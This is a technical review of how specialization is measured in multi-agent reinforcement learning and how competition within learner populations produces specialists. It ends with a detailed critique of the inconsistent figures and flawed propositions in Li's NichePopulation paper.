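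In five-a-side games without kicking, teams with controlled differences between their players' policies scored about 1, the maximum, while teams with identical policies averaged 0.75. In the more varied teams, one player learned to stay back as goalkeeper. Bettini and colleagues argue that this role cannot arise when all players must act alike in the same situation. A shared policy could in principle assign the role by position, for example to the player nearest its own goal, but in their games the players with identical policies typically all chased the ball.

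The best amount of difference between players depended on the task. In two-a-side games without kicking, a target difference of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Teams with no limit on difference failed the five-a-side game with kicking because their players diverged too much to learn common skills, such as dribbling, from one another's experience.

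## How specialization is measured

Bettini and colleagues used a training algorithm that makes soccer players differ by a chosen amount, which requires a way to measure that difference. Researchers have proposed several measures, based on how concentrated one agent's work is, how far apart the agents' policies are, or how well an agent's identity predicts its task. The same team can score high on one measure and low on another.

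### What one agent works on

The Specialization Index (SI) describes a single agent. If α_r is the share of the agent's distribution on regime r, and there are R regimes, Li defines

SI = 1 − H(α) / log R, with H(α) = −Σ_r α_r log α_r

H is the entropy of the distribution. It is log R when all shares are equal and 0 when one regime has the whole share, so SI runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (a single regime).

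An agent with the shares (0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06) has an entropy of 0.669, with 0.163 from the first share and 0.169 from each of the others. Since log 4 is 1.386, its SI is 1 − 0.669/1.386 = 0.52, only about halfway up the scale even though 82% of its weight is on one regime. An agent that splits its time evenly between two regimes and ignores the other two scores almost the same, 0.50. SI also depends on the number of regimes. With six regimes, an agent with 82% on one and the rest spread evenly scores 0.58.

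Li applies the same formula to the prediction methods a learner uses, and adds a population measure called coverage, which is the fraction of methods that at least one learner uses more than 30% of the time. If there are five methods and every learner divides its time equally among the same three, coverage is 60%, so only coverage above 60% shows that some learners differ.

A more serious problem is that SI, like any average of individual scores, does not measure whether agents specialize in different things. Four agents all at (1, 0, 0, 0) have a mean SI of 1 but no division of labor. Li's proposition about environments with a single dominant regime is that the expected SI falls to 0 as that regime takes over, but under the definition above it rises to 1. The proof reaches 0 only by redefining specialization, partway through, as learners choosing different regimes.

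### Separating concentration from division of labor

A short calculation shows how much of an average SI comes from division of labor. Let ᾱ be the average of the agents' distributions. By definition,

mean SI × log R = log R − mean H(α_i)

Adding and subtracting H(ᾱ) gives

mean SI × log R = [ H(ᾱ) − mean H(α_i) ] + [ log R − H(ᾱ) ]

The first bracket is the mutual information between agent and regime, with every agent counted equally. It measures how much knowing which agent is at work reduces uncertainty about the regime. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of ᾱ from the uniform distribution, which measures how unevenly the team's work as a whole is spread across regimes. Only the first depends on differences between agents.

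The table applies this to teams of four agents in four regimes. Both parts are divided by log 4, so they add up to the mean SI.

| Team | Mean SI | Mutual information | Lopsidedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two agents on one regime, two on another | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each agent on a different regime | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All at (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Each with 0.7 on a different regime, 0.1 on the rest | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

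The last two teams have the same SI, even though the agents in one are copies of each other and the agents in the other have divided the regimes among themselves.

A lopsided distribution may not reflect a preference. If a market rises 70% of the time and spends 10% of the time in each of three other conditions, an agent that is equally active at all times has the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and an SI of 0.32. Measuring each agent's divergence from the environment's regime frequencies instead of the uniform distribution removes this effect. The same derivation holds with those frequencies replacing the uniform distribution in its second part, and the mutual information doesn't change.

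### How far apart the policies are

System Neural Diversity (SND) compares what different agents would do in the same situation. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compute it as follows:

1. They run the team for several episodes and collect the observations its agents receive.
2. They feed each observation to every agent's policy and measure the distance between the resulting action distributions for each pair of agents.
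3. They average the distances over all observations and all pairs.

For n agents and a set O of observations, this is

SND = 2 / ( n(n − 1)|O| ) × Σ_{i<j} Σ_{o∈O} W_2( π_i(o), π_j(o) )

W_2 is the Wasserstein distance, the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions, it is the square root of the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations. If one robot steers at 1 on average and another at −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, the distance is 2. If the standard deviations shrink to 0.02, the distance stays at 2, while the KL divergence grows from 50 to 5,000. This contrast matters because trained policies often become nearly deterministic.

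Adding a third agent that is as far from the first two as they are from each other leaves System Neural Diversity (SND) unchanged, but adding copies of existing agents lowers it. Bettini and colleagues trained agents to reach one of two goals, with half of the team assigned to each. SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight. The mutual information between agent and goal is one bit for both team sizes, because each agent's identity determines its goal. A large team can therefore have a lower SND than a small one even when both divide labor completely.

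#### What SND misses

A high SND doesn't mean that the differences are useful. The soccer players, for example, diverged too far to learn common skills. Differences can also be useful without raising the training reward. In another of Bettini and colleagues' tests, two identical robots carried an off-center load through a gap. Separate policies earned the same reward as a shared policy but had a much higher SND. The separate policies held up better when the researchers added noise to the observations after training.

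SND can also be 0 in a team that divides its work. Agents with one shared policy may take different roles because they stand in different places, but SND compares how they would respond to the same observation, and those responses are identical. If the network receives agent identifiers, SND depends on whether the researcher treats the identifier as part of the observation or as part of the agent's policy. Many versions of QMIX, MAPPO and IQL give the network identifiers, so this choice alone could determine whether they appear to specialize.

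SND depends as much on the observations as on the policies. Suppose two drivers act identically on open roads, but their action distributions are 2 apart at junctions. If junctions make up 10% of the observations, SND is 0.2, and if they make up half, it is 1. Each team generates its own observations, so two methods are usually scored on different data. In one task, two robots of different sizes had to carry a bar through a wall with one large gap and one small one. A shared policy never got them through, because the robots couldn't observe their own sizes. Separate policies succeeded, but their SND fell during training, since the robots needed to behave differently only while lining up with the gaps.

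Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy distance that weights each observation by how often it occurs, using observations sampled from the training episodes. SND already weights situations similarly by averaging over those observed. Their method adds a learned representation that puts different kinds of action distribution on a common scale, and it can also compare agents' sensors, movement and rewards. Its results still depend on which episodes are sampled.

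A common scale would help compare these algorithms. SND's formula is for continuous actions, but QMIX and IQL choose among discrete actions. For them, a simple alternative is the share of observations on which two agents prefer different actions.

### Role diversity and social entropy

Role diversity, from Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, consists of three measures, each averaged over pairs of agents:

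- The action-based measure averages each agent's action probabilities over a long stretch of an episode and compares the averages. Two soccer players who pass a ball back and forth act differently at each moment but have similar roles by this measure.
- The trajectory-based measure uses the overlap between the areas that two agents observe. More overlap means less diversity.
- The contribution-based measure is the difference between two agents' learned values, divided by the largest value in the team.

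The researchers calculated these measures from teams trained with VDN and separate networks, then compared training methods on SMAC and particle tasks. Separate networks tended to do better where action-based diversity was high. One such map had four Marines against four Zealots, which shows that agents of the same type can still develop different behavior. On maps with four different unit types, where the contribution-based measure exceeded 0.5, VDN beat QMIX by a wide margin. Against five Zealots, VDN earned a reward of 15.3, IQL 6.5 and QMIX 3.6, all with separate networks.

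The contribution-based measure is hard to compare between algorithms because a QMIX agent's value is not an estimate of the return, as an IQL agent's is. A difference between two QMIX agents' values may therefore not reflect what they contribute.

Social entropy, an older measure than SND, groups agents that behave alike into classes and takes the entropy of the class sizes (Balch, 2000, *Hierarchic Social Entropy*). Three agents of one kind and one of another give 0.81 bits, and four agents that all differ give 2 bits. This ignores how different the classes are, so a hierarchic version sorts the agents repeatedly, loosening the standard for counting as alike each time, and adds up the entropies. Unlike SND, the hierarchic version rises when a team gains another equally different agent. Balch found that homogeneous teams did better on some tasks.

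Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa (2003), in *Diversity and Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, tried to account for whether diversity is useful. They measure diversity as social entropy and multiply it by its correlation with team performance over the course of learning, so a diversity of 5 and a correlation of 0.4 give a specialization of 2. Their simulated robots pulled sticks from the ground, which took two robots per stick, and each learned how long to hold a stick while waiting for help. With four sticks, measured specialization was much lower for five or six robots than for two to four, because with more robots than sticks a robot was always free to help. Diversity alone didn't show this drop clearly. The correlation doesn't prove that diversity improved performance, because agents that start out identical usually become both more different and more skilled as they train, and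 these changes can have separate causes.

### Who does which task

Biologists measure division of labor with mutual information. They count how often each individual does each task, compute the mutual information between individual and task, and divide it by an entropy so that groups of different sizes can be compared. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* uses such an index for fish of different size classes.

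The measure can be calculated in two directions, from agent to task and from task to agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 do only task A, agents 3 and 4 do only task B, and all four act equally often. Knowing the agent removes the full one bit of uncertainty about the task, so the score in that direction is 1. Knowing the task leaves two possible agents, which removes only one of the two bits of uncertainty about the agent, so the score in that direction is 0.5. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* reports both directions for wasps that collect fluid, pulp or flesh.

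*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* applies the same quantity to the cooking game Overcooked, under the name Jensen-Shannon divergence. The paper computes each of two agents' distributions over seven actions, such as picking up onions or serving soup, and averages their KL divergences from the combined distribution. This equals H(ᾱ) − mean H(α_i), the mutual information in the SI calculation above. In bits, it is 0 when both cooks make whole soups and 1 when they have no actions in common.

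The researchers trained pairs of PPO agents in 3,200 kitchens and kept the best of five runs in each. About 49% of the pairs had a specialization score above 0.9, and 22% scored below 0.1. Scores tended to be lower in kitchens predicted to allow more parallel work, with a correlation of −0.49. But in larger state spaces, agents tended to specialize even where two generalists should have been faster. A high score can therefore mean that agents failed to learn a better generalist strategy.

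#### Measuring the best agent for each input

*Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to measure specialization when comparing training methods, though its networks reconstruct partly hidden images and don't act for a shared reward. The images come from six domains, such as faces, flowers and aerial photographs, and the networks are never told which domain an image belongs to. The network with the lowest error on a test image counts as the expert for that image. Specialization is the mutual information between expert and domain, divided by the smaller of their two entropies.

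The specialization score can mislead by itself. Suppose one of two networks is the expert on a domain that makes up 1% of the images, and the other is the expert on everything else. The score is 1. Davtyan and colleagues therefore also report utilization, which is the entropy of the expert's identity divided by its maximum possible value. In this example, utilization is 0.08.

The table shows their results for four networks. The networks were tested on how well they locate hidden parts of an image, and the last column gives the score a population would get if each image went to its expert.

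| How images reach the networks | Specialization | Utilization | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network sees everything | – | – | 0.653 |
| Random split | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.650 |
| Split by image similarity | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.678 |
| One learned router | 0.788 | 0.995 | 0.678 |
| One learned router per network | 0.926 | 0.846 | 0.672 |

The random split separates the effect of specialization from that of having four networks. Its population had an almost perfectly even workload but no specialization, and it did slightly worse than a single network.

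### What a comparison between methods needs

Any index must use the same behavioral data from every method. Davtyan and colleagues do this by measuring each network's error on the same test images, regardless of how images were routed in training. Li's SI is instead defined on a learner's niche affinity, a distribution that each learner in Li's method stores and updates, but QMIX, MAPPO and IQL store no such distribution.

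Counting the regimes in which learners act would not solve this, because all learners in Li's environments face the same regime at each step and would have the same counts. Learners can differ in the method they choose and how well it does. A common record would list the regime at each test step, along with every learner's choice and reward. Researchers could then count how often each learner did best in each regime. Identical learners would often tie, but breaking ties at random would keep the mutual information close to 0.

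A chance baseline is necessary because random behavior scores above 0 on average. An agent that picks among R regimes at random has an expected SI of roughly (R − 1)/(2n log R) after n picks. With four regimes, that is 0.05 after 20 picks and 0.005 after 200. Li's randomly acting learners had an SI of 0.132 with four regimes. Mutual information has the same upward bias, and *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) describes a standard correction that subtracts the average value for random labelings. For a team, researchers can shuffle the agents' names across the recorded steps many times, recompute the index each time and subtract the average from the original index.

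The baseline matters most when methods are compared by ratio. If one method scores 0.6 and another 0.2, the first seems to specialize three times as much. But if chance alone gives 0.13, the scores above chance are 0.47 and 0.07, and the ratio is nearly seven. If the weaker method scores no higher than chance, it shows no specialization and the ratio is meaningless.

Finally, papers have to report task performance alongside the index, on the same test data and with a control team of equal size that doesn't specialize. In the results of Davtyan and colleagues, the split by image similarity and the single learned router both scored 0.678, even though the split was more specialized (0.957 against 0.788).

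## How competition within a population produces specialists

None of these measures explains why learners that start out identical come to differ. In a competitive population method, they differ because each learner's updates, reward or numbers depend on how it does against the others, so it can gain by doing something they don't.

### The cost of a crowded niche

A niche is any source of reward that a learner can concentrate on, such as a patch of food or a market regime. Suppose there are four niches, each worth V per round, and the learners in a niche split its value equally. If eight learners all occupy one niche, each earns V/8. A learner that moves to an empty niche earns V, so the arrangement is unstable. If two learners occupy each niche, every learner earns V/2. A learner that moves becomes the third in its new niche and earns V/3, so no learner gains by moving and the arrangement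 is stable.

A learner gains by moving from a niche with k learners to one with m learners only if m + 1 is less than k. Such moves must eventually stop. Let the total be the sum of V + V/2 + … + V/k over the four niches, where k is the number of learners in each niche. A learner's move changes this total by exactly the learner's own gain, so every move that benefits the learner raises the total, which can't rise forever because the number of arrangements is finite. The total is 2.72V with all eight learners in one niche and 6V with two in each.

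Richer niches attract more learners. If eight learners compete for niches worth 4, 2, 1 and 1, then four, two, one and one of them can settle in these niches, each earning 1. But if one niche is worth 10 and the others 1, all eight stay in the rich one, because 10/8 is more than 1. Competition then makes every learner a perfect specialist in the same niche, so there is no division of labor.

If each of the eight learners instead received the population's total reward, moving from a crowded niche to an empty one would still increase everyone's reward, since it adds V to the total. But once every niche is occupied, the total is 4V however the learners are spread, so having five learners in one niche is as good as having two. When occupants split a niche's value, each learner receives less as the niche gets more crowded.

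### Competing for food and space

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulates a world in which up to 128 agents search for food and water and can attack one another. An agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Water never runs out, but an emptied forest tile has only a 2.5% chance per step of regrowing food, so agents in the same area reduce each other's food supply.

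The agents belonged to one, two, four or eight populations, each with its own network shared by its members. On a fixed map, a single population tended to learn one long route into the interior. Eight populations learned many shorter routes in different parts of the map, which Suarez and colleagues interpret as populations avoiding competition with each other.

The evidence for these niches is a set of maps of where each population went, rather than an index. The maps don't show whether competition or chance caused the differences, because networks with different random starting weights may learn different routes even without competition. The populations forage in different places, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have different skills. Suarez and colleagues call competition a "curriculum magnifier", meaning that it brings out variety the environment already supports, and that a poor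 environment will not yield diverse behavior however many agents compete in it.

### Letting successful species grow

Competition can also change the number of learners in each environment. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019), the members of each species share one network and live on many separate copies of an environment, called islands. After each episode, the method assigns a larger share of each species to the islands where its members earned more reward. Each species has a fixed total size, so when it grows on one island, it shrinks on others.

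The share μ_i on island i comes from a weight w_i through a softmax, which turns any set of weights into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight changes by

w_i ← w_i + b μ_i ( f_i − f̄ ), with f_i = φ_i − c log μ_i

where φ_i is the species' average return on the island, f̄ is the average of f over all islands weighted by the shares, and b is a step size. The term with c keeps some members on poorer islands. Suppose 960 members are divided evenly between two islands with returns of 3 and 1. With b = 0.1, the weights change by 0.05 and −0.05, and the first island's share rises from 50% to 52.5%, or about 504 members. As the island fills up, the return there usually falls, so strategies that work in a small group stop working.

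Leibo and colleagues tested specialization in a game called Allelopathy, in which agents eat two types of shrub. Each type slows the growth of nearby shrubs of the other type. An agent's reward for eating rises as it keeps eating the same type, up to 250 in one version, and falls back to 1 when it switches. Specialists therefore earn more than generalists, and a specialist in one type benefits from a neighbor that clears away the other type.

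Four species of 240 members earned more reward than one species of 960, both in total and per member, even though the islands reached the same population size. A single network has to learn both ways of eating and when to use each, whereas separate networks can each learn one. Population sizes changed in both versions, so the comparison is evidence for separate networks more than for population growth. The game also rewards specialization directly.

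Crowding had a clearer effect in a second game, Clamity, which is about exploration. An agent starts as a clam larva and can settle at any time, after which it grows a shell and collects food. Better spots are more than 10 steps away, but settling immediately is always better than settling one step later in the same area, so agents trained alone never learned to travel. A curiosity reward didn't solve this. Shells that touch collect nothing, so agents in a crowd have a reason to spread out. Species trained in crowds found the better spots and still went there when tested alone. Training in fixed groups of 32 also worked, but less reliably, and the agents later lost the skill.

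The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a more recent system in which AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on the next stage of a task. Agents that help complete the task earn money and more chances to act, while those that keep making useless contributions lose money and may be removed. It reports that specialization and division of labor emerge.

### Exclusion inside a single agent

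Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, applied the idea to one agent with several internal policies. The policies are separate output layers, or heads, on a common network, and one head controls the agent in each episode. If head i acts and the return is R, the loss is

( Q_i − R )² + ( Σ_{j≠i} Q_j )²

The acting head learns from the real return, and the other heads learn from the same episode as if the return were zero. The design comes from VDN, but here the algorithm doesn't have to infer which head earned the reward.

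A head's value for a situation is then roughly R times the probability that this head is the one acting there. If k heads visit a niche equally often, each head's value for it is about R/k, as in the crowding example. The learning rule thus lowers the value of crowded niches even though the task has only one player.

In a maze test, the agent could eat one mushroom per episode. Green mushrooms gave a reward of 0.75 per step for 25 steps, blue ones 1.00 and red ones, which were harder to find, 1.25. With ordinary Q-learning, all nine heads settled on blue. With the exclusion rule, two stayed on green, two on blue and five moved to red. If the R/k approximation held exactly and there were no discounting, the stable split would be two heads on green, three on blue and four on red. Five chose red, so crowding there probably reduced the reward by less than the R/k approximation implies.

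Sunehag and colleagues explain why this drawback can fade. If the agent's history shows which head is in control, each head can learn that the reward is real when it acts, and the other heads no longer lower its estimate. In both of their more complex tasks, where agents combine simulated molecules for reward, all the heads eventually learned the best strategy. They regard this as a success because exclusion is meant to help the agent escape poor strategies, not to keep its heads different. Exclusion alone would therefore not be enough for a population that needs lasting division of labor.

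### Learning only from wins

In other systems, competition determines which learners receive training data. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models companies whose predictors compete for users. All predictors begin with a small random sample of data. Each new user then chooses one predictor, and only that predictor receives the user's data. A single setting controls how many times more likely a user is to choose a correct predictor than an incorrect one.

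When users chose at random, four competing predictors were about equally accurate on every class of data. When users were about 3,000 times more likely to choose a correct predictor, four neural networks that classified hand postures specialized. Three each did well on one of the five postures, and the fourth did well on two. Small differences in the starting data determined which users each network won first, and the data from those users then made it better at serving similar ones.

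Ginart and colleagues found that specialization made competing predictors less accurate on the population as a whole than controls that received the same amount of data drawn at random. These controls separate the effect of competition from that of having less data, which a comparison with a single large predictor would not do. Users could still benefit from competition, because they often chose a predictor that suited them. With nearest-neighbor predictors on the posture data, users received the most accurate predictions when there were 16 competitors; with more, each had too little data.

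### One round of NichePopulation

NichePopulation, the method in Li's January 2026 paper, also lets only winners learn. It has eight learners, which play 500 rounds. Each learner stores two things: beliefs about how well each of five prediction methods works in each regime, and an affinity for each regime. The affinities add up to 1, and Li computes SI from them. A round in the appendix's worked example goes as follows:

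1. The environment draws a regime, which is the same for all learners.
2. Each learner chooses a method by Thompson sampling. Its belief about a method is a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates from 0 to 1. The learner draws one number at random from each of the five curves for the current regime and uses the method with the highest number.
3. Each learner receives a reward, which is a fixed value for that method in that regime plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15.
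4. The algorithm adds a niche bonus of λ(α_r − 1/R), where α_r is the learner's affinity for the current regime r, R is the number of regimes and λ sets the size of the bonus.
5. The learner with the highest score wins. It records one success for the method it used and raises its affinity for the regime. The other seven learners don't change.

The table gives the fixed values in the cryptocurrency example. The momentum methods assume that recent price movements will continue, mean reversion assumes that prices will return to their average, and the trend method fits a straight line.

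| Method | Rising | Falling | Sideways | Volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Short momentum | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Long momentum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean reversion | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Trend | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Two methods are enough to get the best result in all four regimes, long momentum when prices rise or fall and mean reversion otherwise.

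Initially, every belief is flat and every affinity is 0.25, so the learners choose methods at random and all bonuses are 0. In Li's example, the first regime is a rising market, and learner 1 wins with long momentum, scoring 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97. With a learning rate η of 0.1, its affinity for rising markets rises by η(1 − 0.25), to 0.325. Each of its other affinities falls by η/(R − 1), to 0.217; no affinity can fall below 0.01 in this step. Dividing each affinity by their sum gives 0.333 for rising markets and 0.222 for each of the others. The SI of this distribution is 0.013, although Li gives it as 0.041.

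The paper's main text and appendix give different rules for both the bonus and the affinity update. The steps above follow the appendix's worked example. The proof of Proposition 2, also in the appendix, uses another bonus, which multiplies the reward by 1 + λα_r and applies only in the learner's favorite regime. The rules aren't interchangeable, because only an added bonus can penalize outsiders, which it does when its value is negative.

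### What the bonus does

With Li's usual setting of λ = 0.3, a learner with an affinity of 0.82 for rising markets gets a bonus of 0.17 there, while one with an affinity of 0.06 gets a penalty of 0.06. This gap of 0.23 is larger than the noise in either learner's reward. If both use the same method, the specialist wins about 86% of the time. Each win raises its affinity further, which makes it harder to beat.

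The specialist can score higher without predicting better. If it uses short momentum and the other learner uses long momentum, the specialist's average score is 0.80 + 0.17 = 0.97, while the other learner's is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, even though long momentum is the better method. The bonus directly rewards a concentrated affinity, which is also what SI measures.

The bonus can also spread learners across regimes. Every round has a winner, so even a regime without specialists raises some learner's affinity for it. Learners that often lose in rising markets can win in that regime, and with enough wins they become its specialists. Winning only one regime at a time therefore helps spread learners out, as moving to an empty niche does in the V/k example.

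### Competition without the bonus

Li's claim that competition alone produces specialists is based on runs with λ = 0, where the mean SI was 0.33, compared with 0.75 at λ = 0.3. Without the bonus, a learner's affinities only record its wins and don't affect which method it chooses or whether it wins, so any real specialization has to come from the beliefs.

Early wins do affect the beliefs. A learner with no wins in a regime picks each method a fifth of the time. After w wins with one method and none with the others, it picks that method with probability (w + 1)/(w + 5), which is a third after one win and 60% after five. A learner that finds the best method early by chance will therefore win more often in that regime. Learners learn nothing from a round they lose, so the others catch up slowly.

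But a learner keeps separate beliefs for each regime. Learning about rising markets doesn't reduce what it knows about falling ones, so one learner could become the best in all four regimes. In the study by Ginart and colleagues, by contrast, a network trained mostly on one kind of data did worse on the rest. The early winner's advantage also shrinks as the other learners find the best method.

The affinity rule can raise SI without any difference in skill. Suppose a learner has affinities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and now wins equally often in all four regimes. Its next win raises the first affinity to 0.479 if it comes in the first regime and lowers it to 0.374 otherwise, so on average the affinity stays at 0.400. Because the affinity doesn't tend to return to 0.25, the effect of a lucky streak lasts until another streak happens to cancel it. Chance alone therefore produces a positive SI,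 which may be why Li's randomly acting learners also scored above 0.

Unequal regimes have a stronger effect. In Li's example, rising markets occur 30% of the time. Suppose a learner wins in each regime in proportion to how often it occurs, and its affinity for rising markets has reached 0.5, with the rest spread evenly over the other regimes. Its expected affinity for rising markets after the next win is 0.506, which is further from 0.30. All eight learners could drift toward the most common regime, which would raise SI without any division of labor. These calculations use the appendix's rule, and the size of both effects depends on which rule the experiments used.

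### Two propositions that fail as stated

Li supports the method with propositions about when specialization must arise. According to Proposition 1, learners with the same niche can't remain stable, because they share its payoff and one of them would gain by moving to a less contested niche. The V/k example contradicts this, because with two learners in each of four niches, none gains by moving. If sharing were always unstable, eight learners could never settle in four niches, since at least two must share.

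The error is in the comparison of payoffs. In the appendix, Li considers two specialists in rising markets, who each expect half of that niche's value, and one specialist in volatile markets, who gets all of that niche's value. Li concludes that one of the two will move to volatile markets. But a learner that moved there would also get half, so it would gain nothing. Proposition 1 holds if there are no more learners than niches and all niches are equally valuable, because another niche is then empty whenever learners share one.

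NichePopulation also has no step in which a learner moves to another regime. The environment sets the same regime for every learner, and losing doesn't change a learner, so repeated losses in rising markets cannot drive it away from them. Its affinities change only when it wins in another regime.

Proposition 2 gives a minimum for the expected SI after T rounds:

SI ≥ λ/(1 + λ) × (1 − 1/R) × (1 − e^(−ηT/R))

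At λ = 0 the right-hand side is 0. SI is never negative, so the bound is then trivially true, and only the experiments support the claim that competition alone is sufficient.

The bound isn't sound for positive λ either. In the proof, a learner's best affinity for its main regime is λ/(1 + λ) + 1/(R(1 + λ)). With λ = 0.3 and four regimes, that is 0.423. If the other three regimes share the rest equally, the SI is 0.05, but the bound requires at least 0.17 after 500 rounds. The proof derives the minimum SI from an upper limit on entropy. That limit is higher than log R, the largest value entropy can have, so it rules nothing out.

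Li also uses Proposition 2 to explain why learners specialized less in the traffic data, which have six regimes, than in the other data sets, which have four. But the factor 1 − 1/R rises from 0.75 with four regimes to 0.83 with six, so the formula predicts more specialization in the traffic data. Li also treats this factor as an upper limit on SI there, but the learners scored above 0.75 in all five data sets with four regimes.

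## The reported specialization gap with QMIX, MAPPO and IQL

Li's figure of 4.3 comes from an experiment in which NichePopulation, QMIX, MAPPO and IQL each trained eight learners to choose among five prediction methods. Each condition had 30 runs of 500 rounds. The comparison used four of the study's six data sets: daily cryptocurrency prices, daily commodity prices, daily weather in five US cities and hourly sunlight. Each data set has four regimes, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme days in the weather data. The table shows the Specialization Index (SI), with the means added.

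| Method | Cryptocurrency | Commodities | Weather | Sunlight | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NichePopulation | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.756 |
| QMIX | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.332 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| MAPPO | 0.159 | 0.008 | 0.314 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| IQL | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.332 | 0.138 | 0.167 |

The ratio of the means, 0.756 to 0.167, is 4.5, not the stated 4.3. That figure matches the ratio for the cryptocurrency data alone, 0.758 to 0.175. On the other data sets, the ratio ranges from 2.2 for weather to 32 for commodities, so no single ratio describes the results well.

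The size of the gap also depends on which score is treated as zero. Li's randomly acting learners had an SI of 0.132 with four regimes. Subtracting that leaves 0.624 for NichePopulation and 0.035 for QMIX, which raises the ratio between them from about 4.5 to about 18. On commodities, QMIX scored well below the random learners, which is strange.

Li also reports effect sizes of 16 to 32 standard deviations, but these compare NichePopulation with eight learners that all use one fixed method and have an SI of about 0.002, not with QMIX, MAPPO or IQL.

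### Where the baselines' scores come from

QMIX, MAPPO and IQL store no affinities, and Li doesn't explain what replaced them in the SI calculation. The answer may be in the public repository of code and data that the paper points to.

QMIX and IQL have the same scores to three decimals on all four data sets, although QMIX trains its learners through a mixing network and IQL doesn't. The match is harder to explain because Li took the settings from the original papers. In Tan's 1993 paper, the original for IQL, the hunters kept tables of values, whereas the QMIX agents of Rashid and colleagues share one neural network. Two such different learners are unlikely to match four times by chance.

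MAPPO scores 0.016, 0.016, 0.018 and 0.018 lower than QMIX. So the score varies a lot between data sets but hardly at all between algorithms. This would be surprising if the score measured what each algorithm had taught its learners.

One possible explanation is that the scores reflect how often each regime occurs, because counting the regimes in which a learner acted reproduces those frequencies. If 60% of days were clear, 30% cloudy, 8% rainy and 2% extreme, every learner would score 0.32 on weather, whatever it had learned. A data set with evenly balanced regimes would give a score near 0, like the commodities score. This is a guess, and it doesn't account for MAPPO's slightly lower scores.

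The random learners' score is 0.132 on all five of the study's data sets with four regimes, so it apparently doesn't depend on the data. If the baselines' scores do depend on it, Li probably calculated the two sets of scores differently, and the subtraction above isn't valid either.

### Inconsistent figures for NichePopulation

NichePopulation's own scores have problems too. An appendix follows four learners through 500 rounds and lists an SI for each. One learner ends with affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 and a listed SI of 0.71, but earlier in the same appendix Li applies the formula to the same affinities and gets 0.518. The other three learners' final SIs are also too high.

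| Learner's main regime | Affinity for it | SI listed | SI by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Falling | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Sideways | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Volatile | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The listed values average 0.63 and the correct ones 0.45. Li may have made up the example for illustration, in which case the error doesn't affect the experiments. But a mean SI of 0.756 corresponds to a learner with about 93% of its affinity on one regime, and none of the four learners comes close to that. Checking the code behind the main results would show whether it uses the stated formula.

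Li also gives up to three different scores for what appears to be the same configuration. The SI on weather is 0.758 in the main results, 0.716 in the comparison with the baselines and 0.71 in the appendix. For traffic, which is not part of that comparison, it is 0.573 in one place and 0.68 in another. This gap of 0.107 is much larger than the chance variation expected between sets of runs, since a standard deviation of 0.051 between runs makes an average over 30 runs uncertain by only about 0.01.

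These errors affect the size of the gap more than its direction. A mean of 0.45 would still be far above 0.167 if the two numbers measured the same thing.

### Results without the niche bonus

NichePopulation's niche bonus directly rewards what SI measures, so comparing QMIX with NichePopulation without the bonus (λ = 0) is more informative. The table shows how SI changes with λ. Li did not test the baselines on the last two data sets.

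| Data | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 0.314 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.856 | 0.175 |
| Commodities | 0.302 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.848 | 0.024 |
| Weather | 0.305 | 0.412 | 0.758 | 0.858 | 0.332 |
| Sunlight | 0.256 | 0.383 | 0.764 | 0.853 | 0.138 |
| Traffic | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.573 | 0.790 | – |
| Air quality | 0.501 | 0.588 | 0.826 | 0.800 | – |

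On the weather data set, QMIX (0.332) and MAPPO (0.314) both score higher than NichePopulation without its bonus (λ = 0), which scores 0.305. Across the four data sets compared, NichePopulation's mean without the bonus is 0.294, 1.8 times QMIX's. Most of the reported gap therefore depends on the bonus.

Li anticipates this objection and concludes that competition causes specialization while the bonus only speeds it up. The evidence is that the mean score over all six data sets at λ = 0 is 0.329, about 2.5 times the random learners' score. If the bonus affects only the speed, longer runs at λ = 0 should eventually reach the level of runs at λ = 0.3, but every run lasted 500 rounds. Li also argues that no bonus could produce specialists without competition, but reports no condition with the bonus and no competition.

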